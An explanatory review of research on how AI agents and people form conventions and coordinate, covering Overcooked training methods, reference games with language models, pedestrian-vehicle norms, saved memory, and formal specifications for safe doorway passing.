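A designer who doesn't want to write down a formula for how people adapt can train the agent with partners that do. Training two adaptive agents together is risky, because they tend to develop private conventions. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, avoid this by training in stages:

1. They write several fixed policies, each committed to one way of doing the task.
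2. They train a set of partners with these fixed policies. Because such a partner doesn't know which policy it will meet, it has to learn to adapt.
3. They freeze those partners and train the final agent with them.

At every stage only one side learns, so the two can't invent a code together.

The test is a version of Overcooked with three possible salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each cook, and the cooks can't discuss which salad to make. The agent succeeded 90% of the time with eight adaptive partners it hadn't met in training, compared with 57.5% for the next best method. The success rates for individual partners are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that the ten rounds with each partner repeated the same five episodes. If so, the averages probably rest on less data than ten separate rounds per partner would provide.

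A fuller version of the work, *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), reports an 82% success rate with new partners. It also retrained the rival agents by the same staged method, and all of them improved, one from 35% to 92% and another from 53% to 87%. Two of the retrained rivals clearly beat the researchers' own network and a third matched it, so the improvement comes mainly from the choice of training partners. Rivals trained only with fixed partners had succeeded about 95% of the time with such partners.

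The partners from the second stage learned to wait, and in 85.5% of episodes they committed to a salad only after the fixed policy had shown which one it was making. The final agent, which had practised with partners that wait, learned to go first. It committed before its partner in 79.6% of episodes, and the partner then took up the same salad 84% of the time. The rivals in their original form went first in only 23% to 46% of episodes, and often both cooks waited for each other or kept changing their minds.

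In a harder version, each partner can make only some of the salads. The final agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it, which tested whether the partner could use it. Partners who could use it fetched the matching ingredient after a median of 12 steps, and the others took 29. When the partner couldn't use it, the agent switched in 61% of episodes to a salad the partner could make. But only 21% of the episodes in which it switched ended in success, so switching usually didn't make up for a wrong first guess.

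Twenty-five people then played two rounds of five episodes with this agent and with PACE, an agent trained only with fixed partners. They delivered the salad in 79.6% of episodes with the new agent and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). The success rate rose during a round with the new agent but stayed flat with PACE. People also rated the new agent as more adaptive.

It's less clear who adapted to whom. An agent that commits early gives the person something to follow, and people would probably improve over five episodes even with a cook that always made the same salad. The study didn't include such a cook, or a version of PACE trained in stages.

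### Leading or following

An agent that always goes first will sometimes lead a partner who can't follow. *ConventionPlay* addresses this by training the agent with a mix of partners, some of whom stick to one convention while others can adapt to several, but never to all. The paper compares the agent to a chef who joins a kitchen and can either fit in with how the cooks already work or propose something better by starting to do it. The right choice depends on what the other cooks can do, which the chef can learn only by trying.

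Trying is often worthwhile. Suppose two players have 20 rounds together and their current convention earns 1 point a round, while a better one would earn 2. The agent tries the better one for three rounds and scores nothing while its partner makes up their mind. If the partner follows, the remaining 17 rounds earn 34 points instead of the 20 they would have had, a gain of 14. If the partner doesn't, the agent goes back, having lost 3. If the partner will follow with probability p, the attempt is worth making when

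14p > 3(1 − p),

which means that p only has to exceed 3/17, or about 18%.

The trained agent does something like this. When its partner was committed to the worst convention in a simple matching game, ConventionPlay kept trying alternatives for three to six rounds, while most earlier methods gave in after one to three. The paper tests the agent in this game, in a game where two players have to meet at a landmark, and in a simulated factory where they share tools. These are the average scores, on a normalised scale, when every convention has a different value:

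| Game | Fixed partners: best earlier method | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: best earlier method | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 37.4 | 36.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Factory | 44.3 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

The difference is largest in the factory because most earlier agents had learned only to follow. When they met a partner that was also waiting to follow, both kept repeating noncommittal actions. When all conventions are equally good, looking for a better one gains little, and some earlier methods did as well or better. All of the partners were programs, which can't get annoyed, as a person might after three rounds of apparent non-cooperation.

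### Routines that are easy to learn

A robot can also help its partner adapt by being predictable. *Generating Pattern-Based Conventions for Predictable Planning in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lohrmann, Stull and colleagues, 2023) presents PACT, a method that chooses an order for the robot's tasks that people can easily learn. The order follows one or two simple rules about visible features, for example "red before blue before yellow, and within each colour, circles before squares".

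PACT scores every possible pattern by adding two terms at each step, and lower scores are better. The first term is the entropy of the robot's next task, which measures how uncertain the task is to someone who knows the pattern. It is zero if the pattern leaves only one option and one bit if it leaves two equally likely options. The second term is a penalty that applies if other patterns would have produced the same moves so far, since an observer might then learn the wrong one. The penalty grows with the number of patterns that still fit and with how much they disagree about what comes next.

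Lohrmann and colleagues tested PACT in a guessing game. Nine blocks of different colours and shapes lay on a table, and on each turn the person and a robot arm secretly chose a type of block. If they matched, the robot removed it. If they didn't, the robot chose the same type again until the person got it right. One group's robot followed the pattern with the best score, and another's followed a pattern with a middling score. In the third group, the robot chose blocks in the order that would earn the most points, which depended on values the person couldn't see. The researchers analysed the data of 27 people, whose average scores were:

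| Robot's order | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most points | 6.8 | 27.1 | 21.7 |
| Middling pattern | 52.0 | 60.3 | 79.5 |
| PACT pattern | 71.3 | 78.7 | 88.1 |

Both patterns beat the third order in every round, but the third order was a weak comparison because its hidden values changed each round, leaving nothing to learn. The difference between the two patterns is a better test of PACT's scoring. It wasn't significant, though with about nine people in each group, only a large difference would have been. People were, however, more likely to think that the PACT robot had picked the right block for the team and that most people would be able to understand it.

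Many people in the PACT group played perfect rounds, but fewer than half of the group could fully explain the pattern afterwards. Some had learned to coordinate with the robot without being able to state the convention they were using. In the group with no visible pattern, about half were convinced that there was one and that they would find it if they played longer.

With PACT, only the person adapted. The robot fixed its order before the game and ignored what the person did. Methods that infer a partner's type do nearly the reverse, and combining the two approaches isn't straightforward, because a robot that keeps adjusting its routine becomes harder to predict.

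### Acting at human speed

People can learn a partner's habits only if they can keep up with the partner. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez ran one agent trained by self-play in Overcooked at two speeds. In the first study, 91 people played with the agent at its native speed of one action per frame. In the second, 85 other people played with the same policy, slowed to match the intervals between human actions. Each person played 20 episodes, and 62 pairs of people provided a comparison.

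The researchers divided the mixed teams' average score by the average for pairs of people or pairs of agents, whichever was higher. A ratio above 1 would mean that mixing people and agents was an advantage. The ratio was 0.13 at native speed and 0.75 at human speed.

This overstates how much slowing the agent down helped. Two agents at native speed cook far faster than any person, so the first figure compares the mixed teams with a much higher standard than the second does. The comparison with human pairs is fairer, since their scores were the same in both studies. The mixed teams did worse than human pairs at either speed, but the evidence for a gap was much stronger at native speed (p < 0.001) than at human speed (p = 0.04).

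The division of work also changed with the agent's speed. At native speed, people did more of every kind of task than the agent did, even though it could act many times for each move they made. At human speed, the agent handled more of the onions and people did more of the plating and serving. Roessling and colleagues point out that the agent had only trained with a partner as fast as itself. Its training had not included a partner who seems to stand still for many frames, so training with slower partners might have worked as well as slowing the agent down. The agent's policy did not change during the games, so any new habits were the person's.

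### No learner can handle every partner

All of these methods make assumptions about how the partner adapts. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. In their setup, Alice and Bob play the same game forever. Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy, and she wants her long-run average payoff to be as good as if she had known his strategy from the start.

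In their first example, the payoffs in each round are:

| | Bob plays b₁ | Bob plays b₂ | Bob plays b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays a₁** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Alice plays a₂** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob follows one of two strategies, and Alice doesn't know which. In the first, he plays b₁ as long as Alice plays a₁, but switches to the safe option b₃ for good if she ever plays a₂. In the second, he plays b₂ as long as she plays a₂, but switches to b₃ for good if she ever plays a₁. Alice could average 2 a round against either strategy if she knew which one he was using. Bob's first move reveals his strategy, but Alice has to choose her own first move before she sees it, and if she guesses wrong, she gets 1 a round for the rest of the game.

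If Alice first plays a₁ with probability p and then sticks to her choice, she averages 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p with the first Bob and p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p with the second. The smaller of these is largest when p = 1/2, so the most she can guarantee is an average of 3/2.

Bob's refusal to forgive may seem extreme, although a person might well stop relying on a new robot that gets in the way on the first day. In Loftin and Oliehoek's second example, Bob doesn't hold a grudge. He uses fictitious play, a standard learning rule in which he counts how often Alice has chosen each action and plays whatever would do best against those frequencies. In this game, he plays b₁ if she has chosen a₁ more than half the time and b₂ if she has chosen a₂ more than half the time.

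Suppose Alice has played a₁ for 100 rounds and wants to know what a₂ is worth. She plays it for 50 rounds and earns nothing, because a₁ still makes up two thirds of her record and Bob keeps playing b₁. He won't switch to b₂ until she has played a₂ more often than a₁, which takes more than 100 rounds. After that she would earn 2 every round. If she had played a₁ for 1,000 rounds, she would need to play a₂ for more than 1,000. The trial she needs grows with the number of rounds she has already played a₁, so no fixed trial period is always long enough.

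The main theorem covers partners who always forgive in the end. Whatever has happened before, if Alice commits to one action for good, her long-run average will settle at a value that depends only on that action. The game has N options, and the players score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For any learning method Alice might use, Loftin and Oliehoek construct a forgiving Bob with whom her average falls short of the best single action by at least

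½ · ((N − 2)/N − δ)²,

where δ can be as small as one likes. With three options, the shortfall is about 0.06, with ten it is 0.32, and with very many it approaches one half.

In the proof, Bob knows Alice's method completely. If she is sure to settle on one action eventually, Bob plays at random until she almost certainly has. From then on, he rewards only an action that she was unlikely to settle on, and she never finds out. If she never stops experimenting, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with each action before she gives up. He plays at random for that long, and would begin to match her only if she stayed a little longer. One of these two strategies also works against a method that sometimes settles and sometimes doesn't.

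### Which assumptions about people help?

The theorem concerns the worst possible partner, and people who cook with a robot don't study its learning algorithm in order to frustrate it. For some learning methods, Bob's strategy may be one that no computer could carry out, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether Alice could succeed with every partner whose strategy is computable. But fictitious play is an ordinary way to learn, so a fixed trial period can be unsafe even with a partner who means no harm.

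An agent can recover from a mistake if its partner has a short memory. Suppose that in the first example, each Bob goes back to his usual action once Alice has made the right choice ten times in a row. If she guesses wrong, she earns 0 in the first round, 1 in each of the next ten, and 2 from then on. She loses 12 points in total, which makes no difference to her long-run average. Known algorithms can achieve the best average when a trial of some fixed length always gives a good estimate, whatever happened earlier. The table-carrying robot relies on a similar assumption, with a memory of three steps. That is plausible for a one-minute task, but much less so for a habit somebody has had for years.

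Loftin and Oliehoek suggest two other assumptions. The first is that Bob never makes his strategy more complicated than it needs to be. If he is sure Alice will play a₁, threatening to punish a₂ gains him nothing, so he will play b₁. If he thinks she might play either, adapting to her is worth the extra complexity. The second is that people reason about each other only to a limited depth. Some people just act, some adapt to people who just act, and some take into account that others will adapt. This rules out any behaviour from Bob that wouldn't make sense as a response to someone he could plausibly expect to meet.

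Nested training and ConventionPlay, which Loftin co-wrote, both rely on the assumption of limited depth. Neither has the kind of guarantee that the theorem rules out in general. Their simulated test partners were also mostly made the same way as their training partners, so good scores with them are weak evidence that people fit the assumption. The trial with 25 people is better evidence, but it is small.

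Some people reason more deeply than these agents expect. In the hallway study by Nikolaidis and colleagues, one participant who had refused to change sides explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." This participant predicted how the robot would adapt and acted on that prediction instead of waiting for the robot to commit. The final agent in nested training learns to do the same with its own partners. Biswas and colleagues don't train their agents with any partner who reasons this way. If both parties commit first, each expecting the other to follow, they can end up making two different salads.

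## Do people and language models form conventions with each other?

The cooks and card players described so far coordinated mostly through their moves. People usually work with a language model by writing to it, so the two also have to coordinate on words. In the tangram game, pairs of people invent names for strange figures and soon need only a few words for each. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do the same with OpenAI's GPT-5, which they ran in October 2025.

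In their version, the director describes one of ten figures and the matcher picks one without replying. Both then learn which figure the director meant. They swap roles after every round and play 50 rounds, so each figure comes up five times. The 109 participants played either with another person or with GPT-5, and nobody told them which. Copies of GPT-5 also played each other.

| Pair | Accuracy, first ten rounds | Accuracy, last ten rounds | Words per description, first to last |
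|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | down to about 30 |

A random guess would be right 10% of the time. The mixed pairs improved, but they finished below the level where human pairs started.

The copies of GPT-5 became more accurate than people while hardly shortening their descriptions. Jones and colleagues take the low starting score as a sign that the copies built their conventions during the game. But the names they used may have mattered little. Once the feedback has shown which figure a 58-word description refers to, a model can find that description in the transcript and pick the same figure when the description is repeated.

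Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, checked whether GPT-5's wording depends on its partner. They compared the words that different pairs used to describe the same figure at about the same stage of the game. If a pair has developed its own names, its members should share more words with each other than with members of other pairs. Human partners did, and the difference grew during the game. With GPT-5, the overlap was close to its maximum both within and between pairs. GPT-5 pairs also used about 129 words a round, compared with 21 for human pairs.

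This result suggests that GPT-5 was learning what a description referred to rather than developing names with a particular partner. It doesn't rule out a convention shared by all copies of GPT-5, because the "strangers" in GPT-5's case were also copies of it.

### Making the model brief

In a second experiment with 142 people, Jones and colleagues gave GPT-5 a "humanlike" prompt with instructions to compare figures to familiar things, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Messages in the mixed pairs were now about as short as those between people. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the original prompt (p = 0.04) but still far below that of human pairs.

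The prompt made GPT-5 seem more human. With this prompt, 59% of the people who played with GPT-5 thought their partner was a person, compared with 12% under the original prompt and 84% when the partner was a person.

Copies of GPT-5 that used the new prompt with each other were brief and accurate. But the researchers had adjusted the prompt based on what they saw in such games, so they had partly fitted it to that pairing.

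### When the partners can talk back

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used photographs of baskets and let the partners chat freely. The director described 12 baskets in order, and the same person or model stayed director for all four rounds. The model was GPT-5.2, with step-by-step reasoning turned off so it would answer quickly.

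Accuracy rose from 80% to over 90% for human pairs but fell from 92% to 77% for two copies of GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at about 85% and dropped by about 15 percentage points a round. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other pairing and didn't improve, although these pairs wrote the most.

Some of these errors had causes other than a failure to form conventions. After the first round, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so any matcher would have made mistakes. It also received the earlier conversation without the pictures, so it couldn't see what the earlier descriptions referred to.

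Zeng, Paige and colleagues repeated the basket game with GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.5 in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (June 2026), this time keeping all the earlier pictures in the prompt. Accuracy was now high in every condition, but the pictures may not be the only reason, because the researchers had also corrected their code.

One experiment compared two ways of asking for brevity, using only pairs of identical models. Under a general instruction to be concise but informative, GPT-5.5 pairs wrote 710 words a round and GPT-5.2 pairs wrote 1,251. An explicit instruction to shorten descriptions over time cut these counts by 76% and 63%, respectively. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 was using 33 words to identify all 12 baskets, fewer than three each, and was right 97.5% of the time. So GPT-5.5 can produce short, stable names, but playing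 the game didn't lead it to do so without the explicit instruction. The two prompts also differed in format, so that instruction may not account for the whole difference.

### Why do the mixed pairs fail?

One explanation is that a model, unlike a person, doesn't get tired of typing long descriptions. This explains the long messages well, but not the mixed pairs' low accuracy, which persisted after the humanlike prompt had made GPT-5's messages brief.

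Another possible explanation is that GPT-5 doesn't consistently reuse descriptions that worked. Most directors in the first experiment stayed closer to their previous description of a figure if it had succeeded. GPT-5 did this with a copy of itself, but not reliably with a person (p = 0.307). Under the humanlike prompt, it did so with people too, but accuracy still lagged.

Jones and colleagues favour the remaining explanation, that people and models see the figures differently. Human pairs used analogies such as "the ice skater" in 68% of their descriptions. Pairs of GPT-5 did so in 5%, and the rest of their descriptions relied at least partly on geometry. The humanlike prompt raised GPT-5's share of analogies to 53%, but an analogy helps only if the matcher can see it too, and a person may not see a dancer where GPT-5 does. Jones and colleagues reached this explanation largely by elimination,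 without an experiment that changed only how the model sees the figures.

The basket study offers a little more support. When Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, these pairs generally did worse than two copies of GPT-5.2. However, the researchers ran each combination at most twice.

### Training a model to shorten

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) got a model to form conventions that people could follow. They trained Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, in simulated games with a second model as the listener. Each game has four pictures, and each picture comes up five times.

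In every round, the speaker produces four candidate descriptions and the listener guesses from each. The shortest one that leads to a correct guess, t\*, is the winner. Training makes the winner more likely relative to every other candidate t in the set

{t : t is longer than t\*, or t led to a wrong guess}.

Suppose the candidates are "a red kite flying over a sandy beach", "the red kite", "kite over the beach" and "red", and only the first two succeed. The winner is "the red kite" because it is the shorter of the two that succeeded.

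This rule doesn't compare a description with those from earlier rounds. But once the listener has seen which picture "the red kite" meant, "red" may be enough, so the speaker begins to choose shorter candidates. The speaker learns to use the history it shares with the listener.

The trained model's messages to human listeners became 41% shorter over a game with photographs, while success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this model than to versions that hadn't learned to shorten their messages.

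Both parts of the rule, success and brevity, were necessary. When a model was trained only for success, its messages grew 7% longer over a game. A model trained only to be brief did little better than chance with an AI listener.

This looks like evidence against the idea that people and models see the figures too differently, but Gemma may have learned more human ways of seeing them before the tangram games. Vaduguru and colleagues had trained its image-processing part on human descriptions of tangrams, because it couldn't tell the figures apart in words. The task was also easier, with four pictures instead of ten, and the model always gave the descriptions, so a person never had to get it to accept a new name.

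Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used examples to teach models to shorten repeated references. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mention in full and later refer to more briefly, then trained the models to prefer the full version for a first mention and the brief one for a repeated mention. A model trained only to prefer the brief version might use a nickname before its partner could know what it meant. The trained models' messages became up to 26% shorter in a word-guessing game they hadn't trained on, where the listener was another model.

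### A partner that rarely asks

People usually settle on a name for something by proposing it and seeing whether the other person accepts it or asks a question. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) looked for this process in puzzles that 40 people solved with GPT-4.1. A "helper" sees a pattern of four pieces, and a "worker" has to build it from a set of 24. The four puzzles use the same four pieces in different arrangements.

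Pairs didn't become more accurate, and their shared vocabulary shrank. One convention did emerge. The software gave each piece a number, which GPT-4.1 mentioned in its messages, and some people began using these numbers in instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". A number is unambiguous for the model, but the person has to remember it or look it up. GPT-4.1 mostly kept its own long descriptions, so people did most of the adapting.

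In September 2026, the same researchers published the most recent of these measurements, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. They replayed turns from the puzzle games to three models and counted how often each asked for clarification. GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Adding look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the models' stated uncertainty. The models often became confident about the wrong look-alike.

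The researchers also asked 210 people to judge recorded moves by GPT-4.1 from the helper's side, without seeing the board in most conditions:

| What people received | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with doubt expressed on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
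| The same, with doubt based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

People couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones using the original messages. GPT-4.1 often just repeated their description, which sounds like acceptance but doesn't show which piece it chose. The person and the model can then keep using the same name for different pieces.

The 36% isn't attainable in practice, because the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to add doubt. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, people also rejected many correct moves. Describing the chosen piece exactly doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and it didn't lead people to reject more correct moves.

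None of these experiments used GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, the models whose cooking programs worked well with programs from other runs. The newest model used was GPT-5.5, and people interacted with it only indirectly, through replayed turns.

### Words and gestures

When people build something together, their conventions may include gestures as well as words. In *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*, Maeda, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 20 pairs of people who built three small LEGO towers four times each. The instructor in each pair recorded speech and hand movements through a headset. The builder, in another room, heard the voice and saw the hands overlaid on the real table.

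The share of instructions that led to a correct tower rose from 74% in the first repetition to 98% in the last. At first, instructors explained the tower block by block and added a name such as "C" near the end, but later they began with the name. In the first repetition, 19 of 20 builders placed the blocks on the grid one at a time. By the last, 11 assembled the whole tower before putting it in place.

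Instructors changed how they used gestures as the names settled. For single blocks, eight of the 20 instructors increasingly used vague phrases such as "here" and showed the position with a hand. Four came to rely on words alone. For whole towers, instructors increasingly gave the position in both words and gestures, apparently to stress what had changed since last time. An assistant that works only from a transcript would miss the positions that those eight instructors showed by hand.

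Maeda and colleagues also simulated agents that learn such names. Each agent starts with five unfamiliar words for five shapes and treats all 5! = 120 ways of matching them as equally likely. It then rules out or favours some of these as instructions succeed or fail. These agents haven't worked with people.

### Norms that strangers already share

A pedestrian and a driver who meet at a crossing have no time to develop their own convention, so they have to rely on norms, here meaning expectations that people bring to any such encounter. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to extract these norms from data and give them to language models.

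In their game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and each can only change speed. Both start with 50 points and lose some for the time they spend speeding up or slowing down. Whoever crosses first gets 50 more. In a collision, the vehicle's score becomes −100 and the pedestrian's −150. The researchers rotated the pairings and hid the partner's identity, so players had little chance to learn each other's habits. Comparing good and bad outcomes in 3,456 games between people, they identified three norms:

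- **Predictability.** It should soon be clear who will go first. The researchers measure this with the entropy −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where the pᵢ are the estimated probabilities of pedestrian first, vehicle first and collision. It is 1.58 bits if all three are equally likely, and 0.57 if one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each.
- **Complementary priorities.** One player should press on while the other yields. Each player gets an angle, arctan(benefit to the other / benefit to self). In smooth crossings the two angles add up to about 90°. The sum is lower if both race and higher if both hold back. The benefits are calculated from speeds and distances, so the angle describes how people move and not what they value.
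- **Respect for advantage.** The player who is closer or faster should usually go first. In otherwise equal conditions the vehicle goes first more often, which fits its smaller penalty for a collision.

The researchers wrote these norms into the prompts of five models. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained four small networks to copy the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each under a different prompt. Twenty-four new people then played against all four networks.

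With the norms, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with a plain description of the game, and 43% higher than in games between people, which came from an earlier experiment with different participants. The fourfold difference is less impressive than it sounds because scores can be negative and a single collision lowers the pair's score by up to 400 points compared with a perfect crossing. The norms also scored 12% higher than a prompt that just put avoiding collisions first, which is a harder comparison.

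The norms also aren't entirely general principles. One norm in the prompt was that a player with a clear head start should accelerate and a player at a disadvantage should keep a steady speed, which is close to an instruction for how to play. This norm mattered most when a network played a copy of itself, because two identical policies need some difference in their situations to decide who goes first, as two identical walkers in a corridor do.

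In games between programs, the networks trained to imitate people all scored lower than the program with the norms. The network trained only on the smoothest human games did worse than those also trained on clumsier ones, probably because it had no examples of how to recover from mistakes.

### Carrying a habit into the next session

All of these games ended within a single session. People who have settled on "the ice skater" may still remember it the next day. A language model's network normally doesn't change during use, so anything it has picked up from a partner has to be in its context, the text and images that the application sends with each request. If a new session starts with an empty context, the model no longer has the convention.

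Applications get around this by saving text and putting it into later contexts. With stored memory, the assistant keeps notes about a person, for example that "the usual report" means the monthly sales table. A project instruction file does the same for a piece of work. For instance, a coding assistant can load a file at the start of every session that lists the team's naming conventions and which tests to run first.

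Either way, someone or something has to put an assistant's habit into words for it to last. This is the reverse of what happened in the family that gathers for dinner at the same time every evening, where an explicit arrangement became implicit. A saved rule isn't necessarily an agreed plan, though, because the assistant may have written it down without discussing it with anyone.

A note can also preserve a name without recording what it referred to, as happened when GPT-5.2 had the old conversation without the pictures. Even a complete record may not be enough to make a model shorten its descriptions. GPT-5.5 had every earlier word and picture and still wrote long descriptions until its prompt included an instruction to shorten them.

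*A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) describes a more careful record for a machine matcher, with separate lists for names the partners have settled on, names still under negotiation and names they have ruled out. A record that lists only settled names can't show that the person had accepted a name only by not objecting to it. *Private Etymology* (2026) explores how symbols that belong to one person and one AI could last over a long relationship and still be open to revision.

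Where an application saves a habit also determines who encounters it next. If the habit is in a user's personal memory, the assistant carries it into that person's other projects, where "the usual report" may mean a different report. A new colleague who joins a project with a saved project file finds the assistant already using names the colleague has never heard. In the tangram game, human directors went back from "the" to "a" when describing figures to a new matcher. An assistant can do the same only if its record includes who was present when a name came into use.

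## What should such coordination guarantee, and how can that be written down?

A specification states precisely what the parties together must, may or must never do. If Kate and Dan agree that Dan will make the lasagna, anyone can later check whether he did. When two parties never agreed on anything, there is no plan to compare their behaviour with, so the specification has to limit either the outcomes or the actions that each party may take.

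Suppose a person is trying to leave a room while a robot is trying to enter it, through a doorway wide enough for only one of them. At each moment, each either goes or waits. If both go, they collide, and if both wait, neither gets through. Robot researchers use this situation as a standard test. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) lists it among its scenarios and counts a run as successful if there is no collision or obstruction.

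### Scoring the pair

The simplest specification is a score, usually the expected joint return, the sum of rewards that agents are trained to maximize. Suppose a robot and a person must go through a doorway one at a time, each taking two seconds, and together they earn 20 points minus the number of seconds until both are through. A robot that always lets the person go first scores 16 with someone who walks straight ahead, but 10 with someone who first looks at their phone for six seconds.

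Most of that difference is due to the person. Regret measures only what the robot could have done better with this particular partner. If h is the person's policy and J is the expected joint return, the regret of the robot's policy π is

regret(π) = max J(π′, h) − J(π, h),

where the maximum is over every policy π′ the robot could have used. With the phone user, the robot could have gone first, and both would have been through after eight seconds, for 12 points. The regret is therefore 2. With the brisk walker it is 0.

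Regret is harder to measure than the score because it depends on how the person would have reacted to things the robot never did. A learning agent also cannot guarantee low regret with every partner. Loftin and Oliehoek's theorem about Alice and Bob shows that for any learning method, there is some adaptive partner with whom it will do much worse than its best response.

Scores and regret are both averages, so they can also hide rare disasters. If a collision loses a robot 100 points and a reckless robot collides once in 100 crossings, it loses one point per crossing on average. It still scores better than a careful robot if the two seconds it saves on each crossing are worth more than one point.

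A good score doesn't show that the two parties are coordinating, either. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) measures coordination in Overcooked by counting interdependencies, cases where one cook's action creates a condition that the other's action needs, such as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The interdependence is constructive if the onion ends up in a finished soup and the cooks haven't just passed it back and forth.

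They recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot, to play with four agents that had trained with varied partners. In Counter Circuit, either cook can make soup alone. In Forced Coordination, neither can. The averages were:

| Agent | Counter Circuit: points | Counter Circuit: constructive interdependencies | Forced Coordination: points | Forced Coordination: constructive interdependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
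| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| Fictitious co-play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

Points and constructive interdependencies were strongly correlated in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19). The strong correlation comes largely from the kitchen's layout. The cook with the onions and dishes can't reach the pots, so three onions and a dish must cross the counter for every soup. Each soup takes four handovers and earns 20 points, and all four agents had almost exactly this ratio.

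The Counter Circuit result is more informative. The agents failed to take up between 70% and 98% of the interdependencies that people started. Some of these may not have been offers, since a person might put an onion down to use later themselves. But even the best-scoring agent failed to take up 70% of them, so its score didn't come from working closely with people.

Low interdependence isn't always a fault. A robot that uses another door doesn't rely on the person, and both arrive sooner. The count is useful when the designer has a reason to want the parties to rely on each other.

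### Never collide, and eventually pass

To rule out rare disasters, a designer can state conditions that every single run must meet. Temporal logic is a common language for this. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, explain its two main symbols: □p means that p is true at every future moment, and ◇p means that p is true at some future moment. With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the doorway needs at least these two conditions:

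- Safety: □¬(person in doorway ∧ robot in doorway). The two are never in the doorway at the same time.
- Progress: ◇(person through ∨ robot through). Someone eventually passes.

A robot that never moves can satisfy the safety condition on its own, so safety is of little use without progress. But even the two together allow some bad runs:

| What happens | Never both in the doorway | Someone eventually passes | Both eventually pass |
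|---|---|---|---|
| The person goes, then the robot | yes | yes | yes |
| Each waits for the other forever | yes | no | no |
| Both step forward, both back off, and so on forever | yes | no | no |
| People keep coming out and the robot never gets in | yes | yes | no |
| Both go at once, collide and then squeeze past | no | yes | yes |

When each waits for the other, they are in deadlock, a state in which something should be done but neither party does it. When they keep stepping forward and backing off, the run shows endless interference, because each keeps undoing the other's progress. To rule out the run in which the robot never gets in, the designer needs a stronger condition:

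□(robot waiting → ◇ robot through),

and the same for the person. In words, whenever either of them is waiting, they eventually get through.

"Eventually" has no deadline, so getting through after a week would count. Designers can add one, for example by writing ◇≤10 for "within ten seconds". A deadline also makes failures visible, because a recording can show that the deadline has passed but not that two parties will never get through.

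*Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) uses both kinds of condition and counts a run as a failure if there is a collision or a deadlock. In its doorway demonstration with a person, the robot slows down rather than stopping, lets the person go first, and then follows. An older planner often stopped, which caused a deadlock.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that these formulas don't capture who brings an outcome about. "The car will eventually change lanes" is true even if the car skids into the next lane. They also argue that □ cannot stand for "ought", because if □p is true in temporal logic then p is true, but agents don't always do what they ought to.

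That becomes a problem when the robot has to work out what to do after breaking a rule, but not when the formula only serves as a standard, since a robot that breaks it then simply fails the test. For example, a robot that has entered the doorway although the person was there first has to decide whether to back out or hurry through. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a deontic logic, a logic of obligations, for such questions. In their version, an action is optimal if no alternative beats it whatever the other parties do, and an agent ought to bring about A if all its optimal actions guarantee A. To find out what it ought to do under some condition, the agent considers only the futures in which that condition holds.

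### Restricting what each party may do

A designer can also restrict actions directly. For example, *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) has a rule that the robot waits outside the doorway if the person gets there first.

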